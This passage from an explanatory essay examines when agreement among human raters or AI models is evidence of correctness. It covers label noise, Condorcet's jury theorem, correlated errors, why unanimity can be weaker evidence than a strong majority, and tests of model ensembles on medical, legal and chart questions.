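Hanada and Futami list such errors as a limit of their method. The method still did well on the CIFAR-10N photographs, where an earlier study had found that people's mistakes depend on the image, so it can evidently cope with some dependence. But telling animals from vehicles is easy, and the dependence is likely to be much stronger on disputed claims, where one misleading announcement can fool nearly everyone.

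Knowing how often the labels are wrong is not enough if the program may share their mistakes. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which the labels are 90% accurate and a program agrees with 90% of them. The program's real accuracy could be 100% or only 80%. Out of 100 claims:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 90 correctly labelled claims | 90 | 80 |
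| Right answers on the 10 wrongly labelled claims | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |

Program 1 disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. Program 2 repeats all ten labelling mistakes and makes ten more of its own. Accuracies between these two are also possible. With agreement fixed at 90%, each labelling mistake that a program repeats means one more mistake on a correctly labelled item, so it lowers accuracy by two points.

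If the program's errors were unrelated to the raters', only 100% would fit. Resnick and colleagues describe a 2003 method that corrects scores by assuming the errors are unrelated, an assumption they consider generally unsafe. It seems especially unsafe for a program that learned from human labels, since the program may have learned the mistakes along with the right answers.

### Choosing what to score against

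Resnick and colleagues suggest choosing the target based on two properties of the task. The first is objectivity, meaning that each item has a right answer that does not depend on the raters. The second is what they call equanimity, meaning that a mistake is equally harmful whether the item is obvious or borderline.

A missed tumour does a patient the same harm however hard it was to see, so equanimity holds from the patient's point of view. It may not hold for the hospital, which could face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have found.

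| Is there an objective answer? | Are all mistakes equally harmful? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | One rater at a time, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | One rater at a time, as a practical compromise |
| Yes | Yes | Verified answers; without them, no method has a theoretical justification |

A program can be scored against each rater's labels separately or, more commonly, against the majority vote. Suppose 60% of residents call a toll fair, and a program says "fair". Scored against individual residents, it agrees with 60% of them. Against the majority vote of three randomly chosen residents, its expected score is 65%, and this approaches 100% as the panel grows. A larger panel therefore gives a better estimate of which answer is more popular, but a worse estimate of the share of residents who agree with the program.

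Scoring by majority vote can also rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of readers agree on the label for each of 40 comments, and readers split 55–45 on each of another 60. Program A matches the majority label on the 40 clear comments and the minority label on the 60 close ones. Program B does the opposite.

| | Agreement with the vote of all readers | Average agreement with one reader |
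|---|---|---|
| Program A | 40% | 65% |
| Program B | 60% | 35% |

Program B wins more votes, but most readers would be happier with program A, because the votes that A loses are nearly ties.

Each item can have labels from several raters even when scoring uses one rater at a time. Averaging the scores across raters makes the estimate more precise without adding the bias of a vote. The raters must still represent the people the program will affect. Resnick and colleagues note that careless labels can distort the score, since the method treats every label as a sincere judgement.

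Their compromise for objective questions is harder to accept. It treats wide agreement as a sign that an item is obvious, which is reasonable for a tumour that most radiologists can see. But nine in ten raters also agreed, wrongly, that the toll's revenue went to road repairs, and scoring a program against their answers would reward it for repeating the mistake. If verified answers exist, a researcher can use those instead and give more weight to the more harmful mistakes.

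Larger panels usually bring a program's score closer to its true accuracy, but without verified answers it is hard to know how close. Resnick and colleagues calculated the scores of an imaginary program that is right 99% of the time. When raters were wrong on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones, the program agreed with a single rater only 74% of the time and with the majority vote of five raters 88% of the time. Even when the raters were accurate enough to have a kappa of 0.82, the program agreed with one rater only 94% of the time.

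Adding raters can reverse the ranking of two programs. Resnick and colleagues constructed a case in which one program is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. The better program scores higher when labels come from a single rater (61.5% to 61.4%) but lower when they come from a majority vote of three (63.1% to 63.3%). These differences are tiny and the case required careful construction, so it shows only that adding raters is not guaranteed to help.

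Resnick and colleagues think researchers will rarely need to score an objective task where all mistakes are equally harmful and no verified answers exist, because objective answers usually become available eventually. That may be too optimistic for contested questions. Whether the toll will have paid for itself in ten years has an objective answer, but the council has to decide before that answer is available. Their advice to obtain verified answers for at least a sample of items still seems right.

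### How many raters a program is worth

If residents split 60–40 on whether a toll is fair, no program that gives a single answer can agree with more than 60% of them. A low score against individual raters may therefore reflect a divided population more than a bad program. Resnick and colleagues compare a program with human panels on the same task to distinguish between these two causes.

A program's rater equivalence is the smallest number of raters whose combined labels predict another rater's label as well as the program does. To calculate it, researchers hold back one rater's label for each item and predict it from the labels of one other rater, then two, then three, and so on. They compare these predictions with the program's predictions of the same labels. A rater equivalence of 2.4 means that the program does as well as a panel with three raters on 40% of the items and two on the rest.

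The comparison is fair only if the method of combining the panel's labels is good. Using the share of "yes" labels as the prediction works badly for small panels, because a "yes" from a panel of one becomes a prediction of 100%. Resnick and colleagues instead base the prediction on other items with the same pattern of labels. If two "yes" labels and one "no" were followed by another "yes" 90% of the time, the panel's prediction is 90%. They prove that, with enough items, no other way of combining anonymous labels gets a better cross-entropy score.

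They applied the measure to three existing data sets:

| What the raters judged | What made the predictions | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack | A program trained to detect attacks | 7.63 (4.24 before calibration) |
| Which of two images they prefer | The images' net votes on Reddit | 2.39 |
| Whether a news event is "certainly accurate" | A program that analyses the language of tweets | 0.48 |

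Reddit's figure would have been 11.41 if the researchers had used simple shares, because these make the panel a weaker predictor and Reddit's votes look stronger by comparison. The actual figure is low considering that most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. Those votes predicted another person's preference less well than three people's opinions did.

The Wikipedia result depends partly on what the program is scored against. Its developers had scored it against the majority vote of ten raters and found that it beat groups of three but lost to groups of five. Resnick and colleagues scored it against one rater at a time and used a different sample of comments. Their estimate of 7.63 is imprecise because adding an eighth or ninth rater to a panel hardly improves the panel's predictions.

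The news program did little better than guessing. Raters called events "certainly accurate" 79.7% of the time, and after calibration the program's four possible predictions ranged only from 77.6% to 83.1%. Its predictions were as informative as asking one person to rate 48% of the events. Even a high score would be evidence only that the program could predict which events people believed, because the raters were crowd workers reading tweets and nobody compared their labels with what had happened.

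## When agreement is evidence of correctness

Without the city's accounts, someone who wants to know whether a statement about the toll is true may have only the raters' votes to go on. Getting from "most raters say so" to "it is probably true" takes four premises:

1. The question has a right answer that does not depend on the vote.
2. The raters all understand the question in the same way.
3. Each rater does better than chance.
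4. The raters' errors are sufficiently independent.

The claim that the toll is fair may fail the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a moral question can have a right answer even if moral truths don't exist independently of people. If a society already shares a standard of fairness, raters can be right or wrong about how it applies to the toll. Political questions often fail the second premise. In a presidential election, some voters may be deciding who would best promote the public good, and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, ten raters who all say the toll has reduced "traffic" may be endorsing two different claims.

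### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet stated the other two premises precisely in 1785, in a theorem about questions with two possible answers. If raters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of raters grows.

If eleven raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever six or more of them are:

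P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11, which is 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. The majority of three such raters is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and adding raters lowers that percentage further.

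The 75% is an average over close and lopsided votes. We can use the odds again to measure the evidence from a particular vote. If raters are right 60% of the time, each rater's answer changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Opposing answers cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A nine-to-one vote multiplies the odds by 1.5^8, or about 26. A vote of 60 to 40 multiplies them by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. An agreement score based on shares would rate the second vote much lower (0.6 against 0.9), although it would be far stronger evidence if the raters were independent.

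### Raters who share sources

Real raters are rarely that independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common causes, such as shared witness reports or a noisy room, can still correlate their votes.

Suppose two raters are each wrong on 40% of items. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong on about 23%. When n raters have the same correlation r between every pair, averaging their answers removes as much random error as averaging this many independent answers:

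Effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eleven raters with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 independent raters. A hundred would equal 3.26, and no number of raters could equal more than 1/0.3, or 3.33.

The formula applies to averages. The result of a majority vote depends on both the correlation and which items the raters get wrong together. The table compares three groups of raters. Within each group, all raters have the same chance of being right on a given claim and err independently on it.

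| How often each rater is right | One rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every claim | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 70% on four-fifths of claims, 30% on the rest | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| 87% on half of claims, 33% on the other half | 60% | 56% | 50% |

In the last group, the errors correlate at about 0.3 across all the claims, and a majority vote of eleven raters is less accurate than a single rater. The raters are good at judging half of the claims, but something misleads them about the other half. Voting raises accuracy on the first half and lowers it on the second.

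This makes Condorcet's theorem hard to apply. When raters have all read a misleading announcement, their errors may well be independent once we take it into account, but each rater does worse than chance on claims that the announcement misrepresents. If we ignore the announcement and look at all claims together, each rater does better than chance, but their errors are no longer independent. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence, and argues that the theorem's two conditions hardly ever both hold.

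Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published a more realistic theorem in 2013. It only requires that raters' chance of being right be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. The second group in the table meets this condition and the third does not. When the condition holds, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence helps raters more than it misleads them, plus half the share on which it does neither.

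### Why errors must also be spread out

When a question has more than two possible answers, it also matters whether the raters who are wrong choose the same wrong answer. Suppose the question is "What did most of the toll's revenue pay for?" and 40% of people in each of two cities know the answer is buses.

| | Buses (right) | Roads | Cycle lanes | Police | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
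| City B | 40% | 48% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Random raters from either city are right equally often, and they may answer independently. A large enough panel in City A will almost certainly choose the right answer, while one in City B will almost certainly choose "roads".

Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a threshold. Let c be the share of people who give the right answer, so that 1 − c is the share who are wrong. Suppose that no single wrong answer takes more than 1/L of the wrong share. In City A, the wrong share is 60% and each wrong answer takes a quarter of it, so L is 4. In City B, "roads" takes four-fifths of it, so L is 1.25. If the leading answer is wrong, then:

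Leading share ≤ (1 − c) / L ≤ 1 / L

The second step holds because c can't be less than zero. So an answer with a share above 1/L must be the right one. In City A the threshold is 25%, so the 40% for buses is enough. In City B it is 80%, and no answer reaches it.

If L is 1, the threshold is 100%. No share can exceed that, so no amount of agreement guarantees that the leading answer is right. This is always the case for true/false questions, because they have only one wrong answer for people to choose. Even a unanimous vote on road repairs would not have guaranteed a correct answer. Agreement on an open question can be more informative, since people who are guessing will probably guess different things.

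The threshold allows for the worst case, in which nobody knows the right answer. If we could be sure that at least 30% of people know it, a share above 0.7/L would be enough. But it is hard to be sure of that, and L can't be calculated for a question until someone knows the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on questions with known answers and using the resulting threshold elsewhere. The guarantee then holds only if wrong answers to the new questions are at least as spread out, and a single popular misconception is enough to break it. In their experiments with AI models, errors were often concentrated on one answer. The proof also applies to the true shares in a population, and the leading answer's share among a few raters tends to be higher than its true share.

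### When unanimity is weaker evidence

When nine votes out of ten are good evidence that an answer is correct, ten out of ten may not be better if there is even a small chance that something has gone wrong for every rater at once.

Suppose ten independent raters are each right 80% of the time, and all ten say "true". The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable this vote is if the statement is true than if it is false. Here it is (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million. Now add a 1% chance of a common fault, such as a misprinted form, that makes everyone say "true" regardless of the facts:

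If the statement is true: 0.99 × 0.8^10 + 0.01 = 0.116

If it is false: 0.99 × 0.2^10 + 0.01 = 0.010

For ten unanimous raters, the likelihood ratio drops from about a million to about 12. For twenty, it is about 2. If the statement was as likely to be true as false before the vote, it is 92% likely to be true after ten unanimous votes but only 68% likely after twenty.

Twenty unanimous votes are weaker evidence of correctness than ten, because twenty people who are each right 80% of the time will rarely all agree, even about a true statement. The probability of the fault therefore rises from 1% before the vote to 16% after ten unanimous votes and 64% after twenty.

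This fault makes everyone say "true", so a single "false" vote would rule it out. A less extreme fault might make each rater say "true" 95% of the time. The table gives the likelihood ratio for different vote splits among ten raters.

| Vote | No fault possible | 1% chance that all say "true" | 1% chance that each says "true" 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7–3 | 256 | 256 | 226 |
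| 8–2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 366 |
| 9–1 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 85 |
| 10–0 | 1,048,576 | 12 | 19 |

With the less extreme fault, eight to two is the strongest vote, and a unanimous vote is worth little more than six to four.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, applied this reasoning to police line-ups. Using earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses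 are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues see the same insight in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Their calculations suggest that the rule would have made false convictions much rarer. The Talmud explains the rule by the need to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, so it may not have been meant to guard against shared bias.

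The exact figures depend on guesses about how common and how strong the bias is. Gunn and colleagues also treat each line-up as either fair or badly biased. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, enough unanimous witnesses would restore confidence. But the basic point doesn't depend on these details. Independent errors almost never produce a large unanimous vote for something false, so even a rare shared fault soon becomes the main concern.

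### Does dissent make a consensus more credible?

Dellsén makes a similar argument about scientists in *Consensus versus Unanimity*. In one well-known study, about 97% of the climate-science abstracts that took a position endorsed the view that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming. Dellsén argues that this level of agreement gives a layperson a stronger reason to believe that view than 100% agreement would have.

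A common problem with treating expert agreement as evidence of correctness is groupthink. Once a majority of experts accepts a theory, nearly all the others might adopt it without weighing the evidence. If they do, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the majority's opinion. Groupthink usually leads to unanimity, so a few dissenters are a sign that the experts thought for themselves.

Dellsén illustrates this with a layperson who already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and who puts the chance of groupthink at 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Under these assumptions, support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it, about the number we'd expect if it were true (51 + 0.9 × 49 ≈ 95). If all 100 accept it, the support is only about as strong as if 86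 did.

Dellsén also proves a more general result. Suppose that experts who think for themselves practically never reach wide agreement on a false theory. Then 95 acceptances are better evidence than 100 if and only if:

P(95 | true, no groupthink) / P(100 | true, no groupthink) > P(95 | groupthink) / P(100 | groupthink)

In the example, the left side is about 32, so unanimity would be the better evidence only if groupthink were more than 32 times as likely to produce 95 acceptances as 100. Groupthink normally makes 100 more likely than 95.

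Dellsén accepts the objection that these assumptions are unrealistic, but replies that simplified models can still show which factors matter, as they do in science. Another objection is that laypeople usually have some evidence of their own. Dellsén answers that experts normally have that evidence too and are better at judging it. The argument also doesn't apply where experts are hardly ever wrong. For example, hearing a geologist deny that the Earth is round shouldn't make anyone more confident that it is.

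A harder problem is that dissent is evidence against groupthink only if groupthink would have prevented it. Dellsén suggests that campaigners' success in finding scientists who reject the consensus on climate change should make the consensus more credible. But some people will dissent from almost anything, especially if someone pays them to, and their dissent is little evidence of how the other experts reached their view. Dissent also can't rule out an error that most of the experts share. One of the ten raters disagreed about the road repairs, but the other nine were still wrong. Dellsén's argument seems sound as a warning against treating unanimity as the ideal, but it gives no reason to trust a consensus just because someone disputes it.

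### Looking for the cause of the agreement

Vote counts give only indirect clues about why people agree. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller suggests examining the causes directly and treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. That means ruling out three other explanations: the group was right by luck, something misled all its members, or they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. As an example of the third, leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation in a 1956 report because they wanted to keep physicists from claiming the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

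Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus. The first, "social calibration", is that the parties share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. According to one analysis Miller cites, the consensus document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population failed this test because countries could interpret phrases such as "family planning" in their own ways. The parties don't have to agree fully on theory. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers what the mathematics predicts.

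The second condition, "apparent consilience of evidence", requires several kinds of evidence to seem to support the same conclusion. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that another person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A hundred followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman therefore looked for people who had formed their beliefs at least partly independently. Miller thinks this gives too little credit to discussion and the division of labour, which make people depend on one another but often improve their conclusions. For Miller, the evidence must instead come from methods with different weaknesses.

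The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. The evidence looks varied and consistent, but tobacco companies funded all of it, so their influence explains the consensus better than knowledge does. That explanation would be much weaker if researchers without such funding had reached the same conclusion.

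Diversity is not enough, because different biases can favour the same wrong answer. For about thirty years, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, although bacteria were the main cause. Miller describes three largely independent influences that all favoured the acid explanation. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

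Miller reviews several objections in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Jacob Stegenga argues that diversity is useful but not strictly necessary, because rigorous methods for assessing evidence can also limit bias. He adds that too much diversity can make it harder for a group to apply such methods. Luca Gasparri objects that Miller lists the signs of a good consensus but leaves out how people come to trust one another and combine their beliefs.

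Miller criticises the historian Naomi Oreskes for judging the consensus on climate change by the strength of the theory's evidence, since that evidence would support the theory even if only a minority accepted it, and the consensus would add nothing. Miller's second condition partly shares this problem, because a layperson who can tell whether different kinds of evidence fit together has less need to rely on a consensus. The other two conditions are easier for an outsider to check, since someone running a labelling project can ask raters what they took the question to mean, what they had read and who paid them.

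### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps agreement apart from the evidence behind it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence are consistent. What the authors then report depends on both ratings:

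| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | A level of confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise both ratings | A level of confidence or a probability |
| Low agreement | Both ratings only | A level of confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise both ratings |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and is a judgment rather than a probability. The panel has separate terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66%. *Uncertainty* (2022) reports that the panel still used a confidence scale based on evidence and agreement.

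On this scale, both nine-to-one votes about the toll would count as high agreement with limited evidence. Readers who saw only the agreement score of 0.9 wouldn't know that the evidence was limited.

The two ratings are not entirely independent, since the same authors make both, and people who agree with a finding may think better of its evidence. Discussion can also make a group overconfident in a shared view, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own assessments before it begins. The guidance sets no numerical cut-offs for "high" agreement or "robust" evidence, and authors may assign different levels of confidence to the same pair of ratings. A reader who sees only "medium confidence" can't tell whether the experts disagreed or had little evidence, so under the guidance, authors should explain both ratings in the text.

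## Testing agreement scores against known answers

With enough verified answers, a researcher can measure how well an agreement score tracks correctness for particular raters and a particular kind of question. Researchers have run many such tests on AI models because it is easy to put the same questions to dozens of them. The results seem to conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

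### Designing the test

Researchers should settle in advance everything that could change the score, including who the raters are, how many label each item and how ties count. Otherwise they can easily try several versions and report the one that worked. In a test of AI models that read charts, Khanbayov and Kurban treated numerical answers as matching if they were within 5%. For one of their three models, the choice of tolerance affected whether agreement beat a rival measure.

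It is also worth checking that the raters received what the design intended. Khanbayov and Kurban meant to show each model the same data drawn in several styles, but a software fault made every chart use the same plotting library. In that run, agreement did worse than the rival measure on every model. After they fixed the fault, agreement did better on two of the three models.

Whoever verifies the answers should not see the votes, because a nine-to-one split could sway a close call. The number of items matters too. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 items:

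n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

This assumes that the items are independent. If they instead come in groups of five, each about one announcement, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, to about 541. A researcher who wants this precision for unanimous items alone needs 246 of them, or about 1,230 items in total if raters are unanimous on one item in five.

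The researcher should hold out whole topics when fitting the score. For example, they might fit it to claims about transport and housing, test it on claims about schools, and then repeat the process with a different topic held out.

The report should include AUROC, to measure ranking, and a measure of calibration. It should also give the accuracy at each level of abstention, meaning how often the accepted answers are right when the researcher declines to answer the rest. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the trade-off: a system that declines uncertain questions is more accurate on the others but settles fewer of them. The 500 claims about city spending that ten raters labelled and an auditor checked give this result:

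| Accept the leading answer if | Claims answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten raters agree | 20% | 90% |
| At least nine agree | 40% | 84% |
| At least eight agree | 60% | 77% |
| At least seven agree | 80% | 74% |
| At least six agree | 100% | 70% |

A council that could tolerate one error in six would accept answers with at least nine votes and send the other 60% of claims to the auditor.

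These figures need a simple baseline, such as accepting answers at random, which would give an accuracy of about 70% at every level. A tougher baseline is a measure that is cheaper than a panel, such as one rater's stated confidence. If that measure ranks the answers as well as the panel does, there is little reason to pay for nine more raters.

### Where verified answers come from

Records such as the toll's accounts can settle many claims. In some fields, researchers can also write questions whose answers they know. Khanbayov and Kurban drew their charts from data, so a program could calculate every answer exactly. However, charts made for a test may differ from the charts people use.

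Later outcomes are useful as answers because nobody could have looked them up beforehand. This matters for AI models, which may have seen the answers to older questions in training. But outcomes are partly luck. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, someone who knows this and predicts that it will happen will still be wrong 40% of the time. A low score on forecasts is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the record of good human forecasters on the same questions.

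Many tests of AI models use exam keys, which are often expert opinions rather than verified answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Students and legal staff wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them, usually one for each area of law. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One of these referred to a document the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. A different question, which only one model got right, had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

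Questions that nearly every model gets "wrong" in the same way are a good place to look for mistakes in an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and it didn't match the key. In six of those cases, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right. Bradley says most of the key is sound. A researcher who corrects a key this way should also recheck a random sample of the other items, because correcting only the cases where models agree against the key makes agreement look like a better sign of correctness than it is.

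### Seed questions

Researchers often can't verify any of the answers they want from human experts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method therefore adds seed questions from the same field, whose answers the researcher knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If five of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since this would happen to a well-calibrated expert fewer than twice in a thousand tries. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are well calibrated and narrow, and it can ignore those who do badly.

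In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used 33 earlier studies to test how well experts' results on seed questions, whose answers are known, predict their performance on other questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seeds and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with narrow ranges. The weighted panels were less well calibrated on the held-back seeds, so the gain came from their narrower ranges. Because the held-back questions were also seeds, the comparison can't show how well seeds predict performance on the questions the studies were meant to answer. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) note in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that in research on combining opinions, equal weights are often competitive with weights fitted on questions with known answers.

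Researchers can use seeds, which are claims with checkable answers, to test both individual experts and agreement scores. To test a score, they mix seeds with contested claims so that raters treat both alike, then measure how often the leading answer to a seed is right at each level of agreement.

### Checkable questions may be easier

The main objection to all these tests is that questions with known answers may differ from the contested questions that prompted the research. A score could do well on settled questions and badly on contested ones.

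Tests on medical questions show how large the difference can be. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often eight AI-generated answers to a question all agreed, and how often they were wrong when they did:

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

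Calibrating the agreement score on MedQA would put the chance that a unanimous answer is right at 87%, but on the expert-level test, 21% of unanimous answers were right.

A simple example adapted from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose five AI models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. When a model is wrong, 90% of the time it picks one particular tempting wrong answer, the same for all five, and otherwise it picks an answer that no other model gives. On a hard question, the chance that all five are right is 0.3^5, or 0.2%, while the chance that all five pick the tempting answer is (0.7 × 0.9)^5, or 9.9%.

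| Share of questions that are hard | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 2% |

Only the mix of questions changes between rows; the AI models stay the same. If the models chose the tempting answer in only 30% of their mistakes, unanimous answers would be right 86% of the time even if every question were hard.

How well a researcher can answer the objection depends on why the contested items lack verified answers. If checking them is just expensive, the researcher can pay to have a random sample of them checked. If the answer depends on future events, the best substitute is a set of older questions that people disputed just as much at the time and that events have since settled. Neither approach works for the question of whether the toll is fair.

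Without such a sample, the researcher can infer little about the rest from the checkable items. Suppose the researcher can use the accounts to check 60% of unanimous claims, and the raters are right about 90% of those. Their accuracy on all unanimous claims could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The researcher can narrow this range by checking whether accuracy at a given level of agreement falls as the checkable questions get harder. If it does, as in the medical tests, the raters will probably be even less accurate on contested questions.

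Another approach is to challenge the consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a test in which the models saw retrieved evidence against their unanimous answer and then answered again. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

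Suppose that 200 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones change when challenged. Then 40 wrong answers and 32 right ones would change, so a change is a good reason to investigate. But the other 160 wrong answers would stay the same.

### Does agreement pick out the right answers?

Agreement can rank answers usefully even if it never guarantees that an answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban asked each of three AI models 1,050 questions about charts. They drew each chart in eight styles and measured how often a model gave the same answer across all eight. They compared this measure with the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

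| Model | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The difference for Qwen2.5-VL-3B could easily be due to chance. All three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025.

Agreement predicted correctness less well when the researchers showed a model the same image eight times and let its answers vary by chance, with AUROC about 0.10 lower on average. A model that misreads a chart because of how it is drawn is likely to repeat the mistake when asked about the same drawing, but may not if the chart is redrawn. Switching plotting libraries produced most of the useful variation, and changing colour or font made no clear difference.

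Larger panels show a similar pattern. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. A median of 88% of the models chose the most common answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. Their measure of the difference between these two groups converts to an AUROC of about 0.91, or 0.86 in the larger of the two question sets. Both AUROCs are rough because the most common answer was wrong on only 16 questions.

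The researchers then gave every model the same report, compiled from a radiology reference source. The median share of models giving the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%, and the average share of models that were right rose from 74% to 81%. But the most common answer was right on 149 questions, down from 153. The report seems mainly to have led weaker models to switch to the majority's answer. If a formula for turning agreement into a probability of being right were fitted before the models saw the report, its probabilities would be too high afterwards, because agreement rose and the most common answers got no better.

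Agreement was also informative on Colombian law, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability will not come from consensus. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on five. Unanimous answers were therefore right at least 95% of the time, since the models may not have all chosen the same wrong option on each of those five. The majority was right on about 257 questions in total, including about 162 (79%) of the 205 on which some models were right and others wrong.

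### Does a vote beat one good model?

Manrique and colleagues tested whether voting gives better answers than a single model. The vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it.

The vote scored 0.843, compared with about 0.75 for the average model. It beat 11 of the 15 models and lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2. The vote was therefore a good choice for anyone who didn't know which models were good. But people often do know, and the stronger models here were stronger in most areas of law. In the radiology test, the vote was right on 153 questions and the best single model, DeepSeek-R1, on 148. After the models had read the report, the vote was right on 149 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 154. Both gaps are small enough to be chance.

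*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of combining answers: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular each model predicted its answer would be, and the surprisingly popular rule. Five open-weight models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, each answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The questions were all yes/no and covered general facts, common sense, forecasts and the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. None of the rules consistently beat a single answer from one model, and on the forecasts all five did no better than chance.

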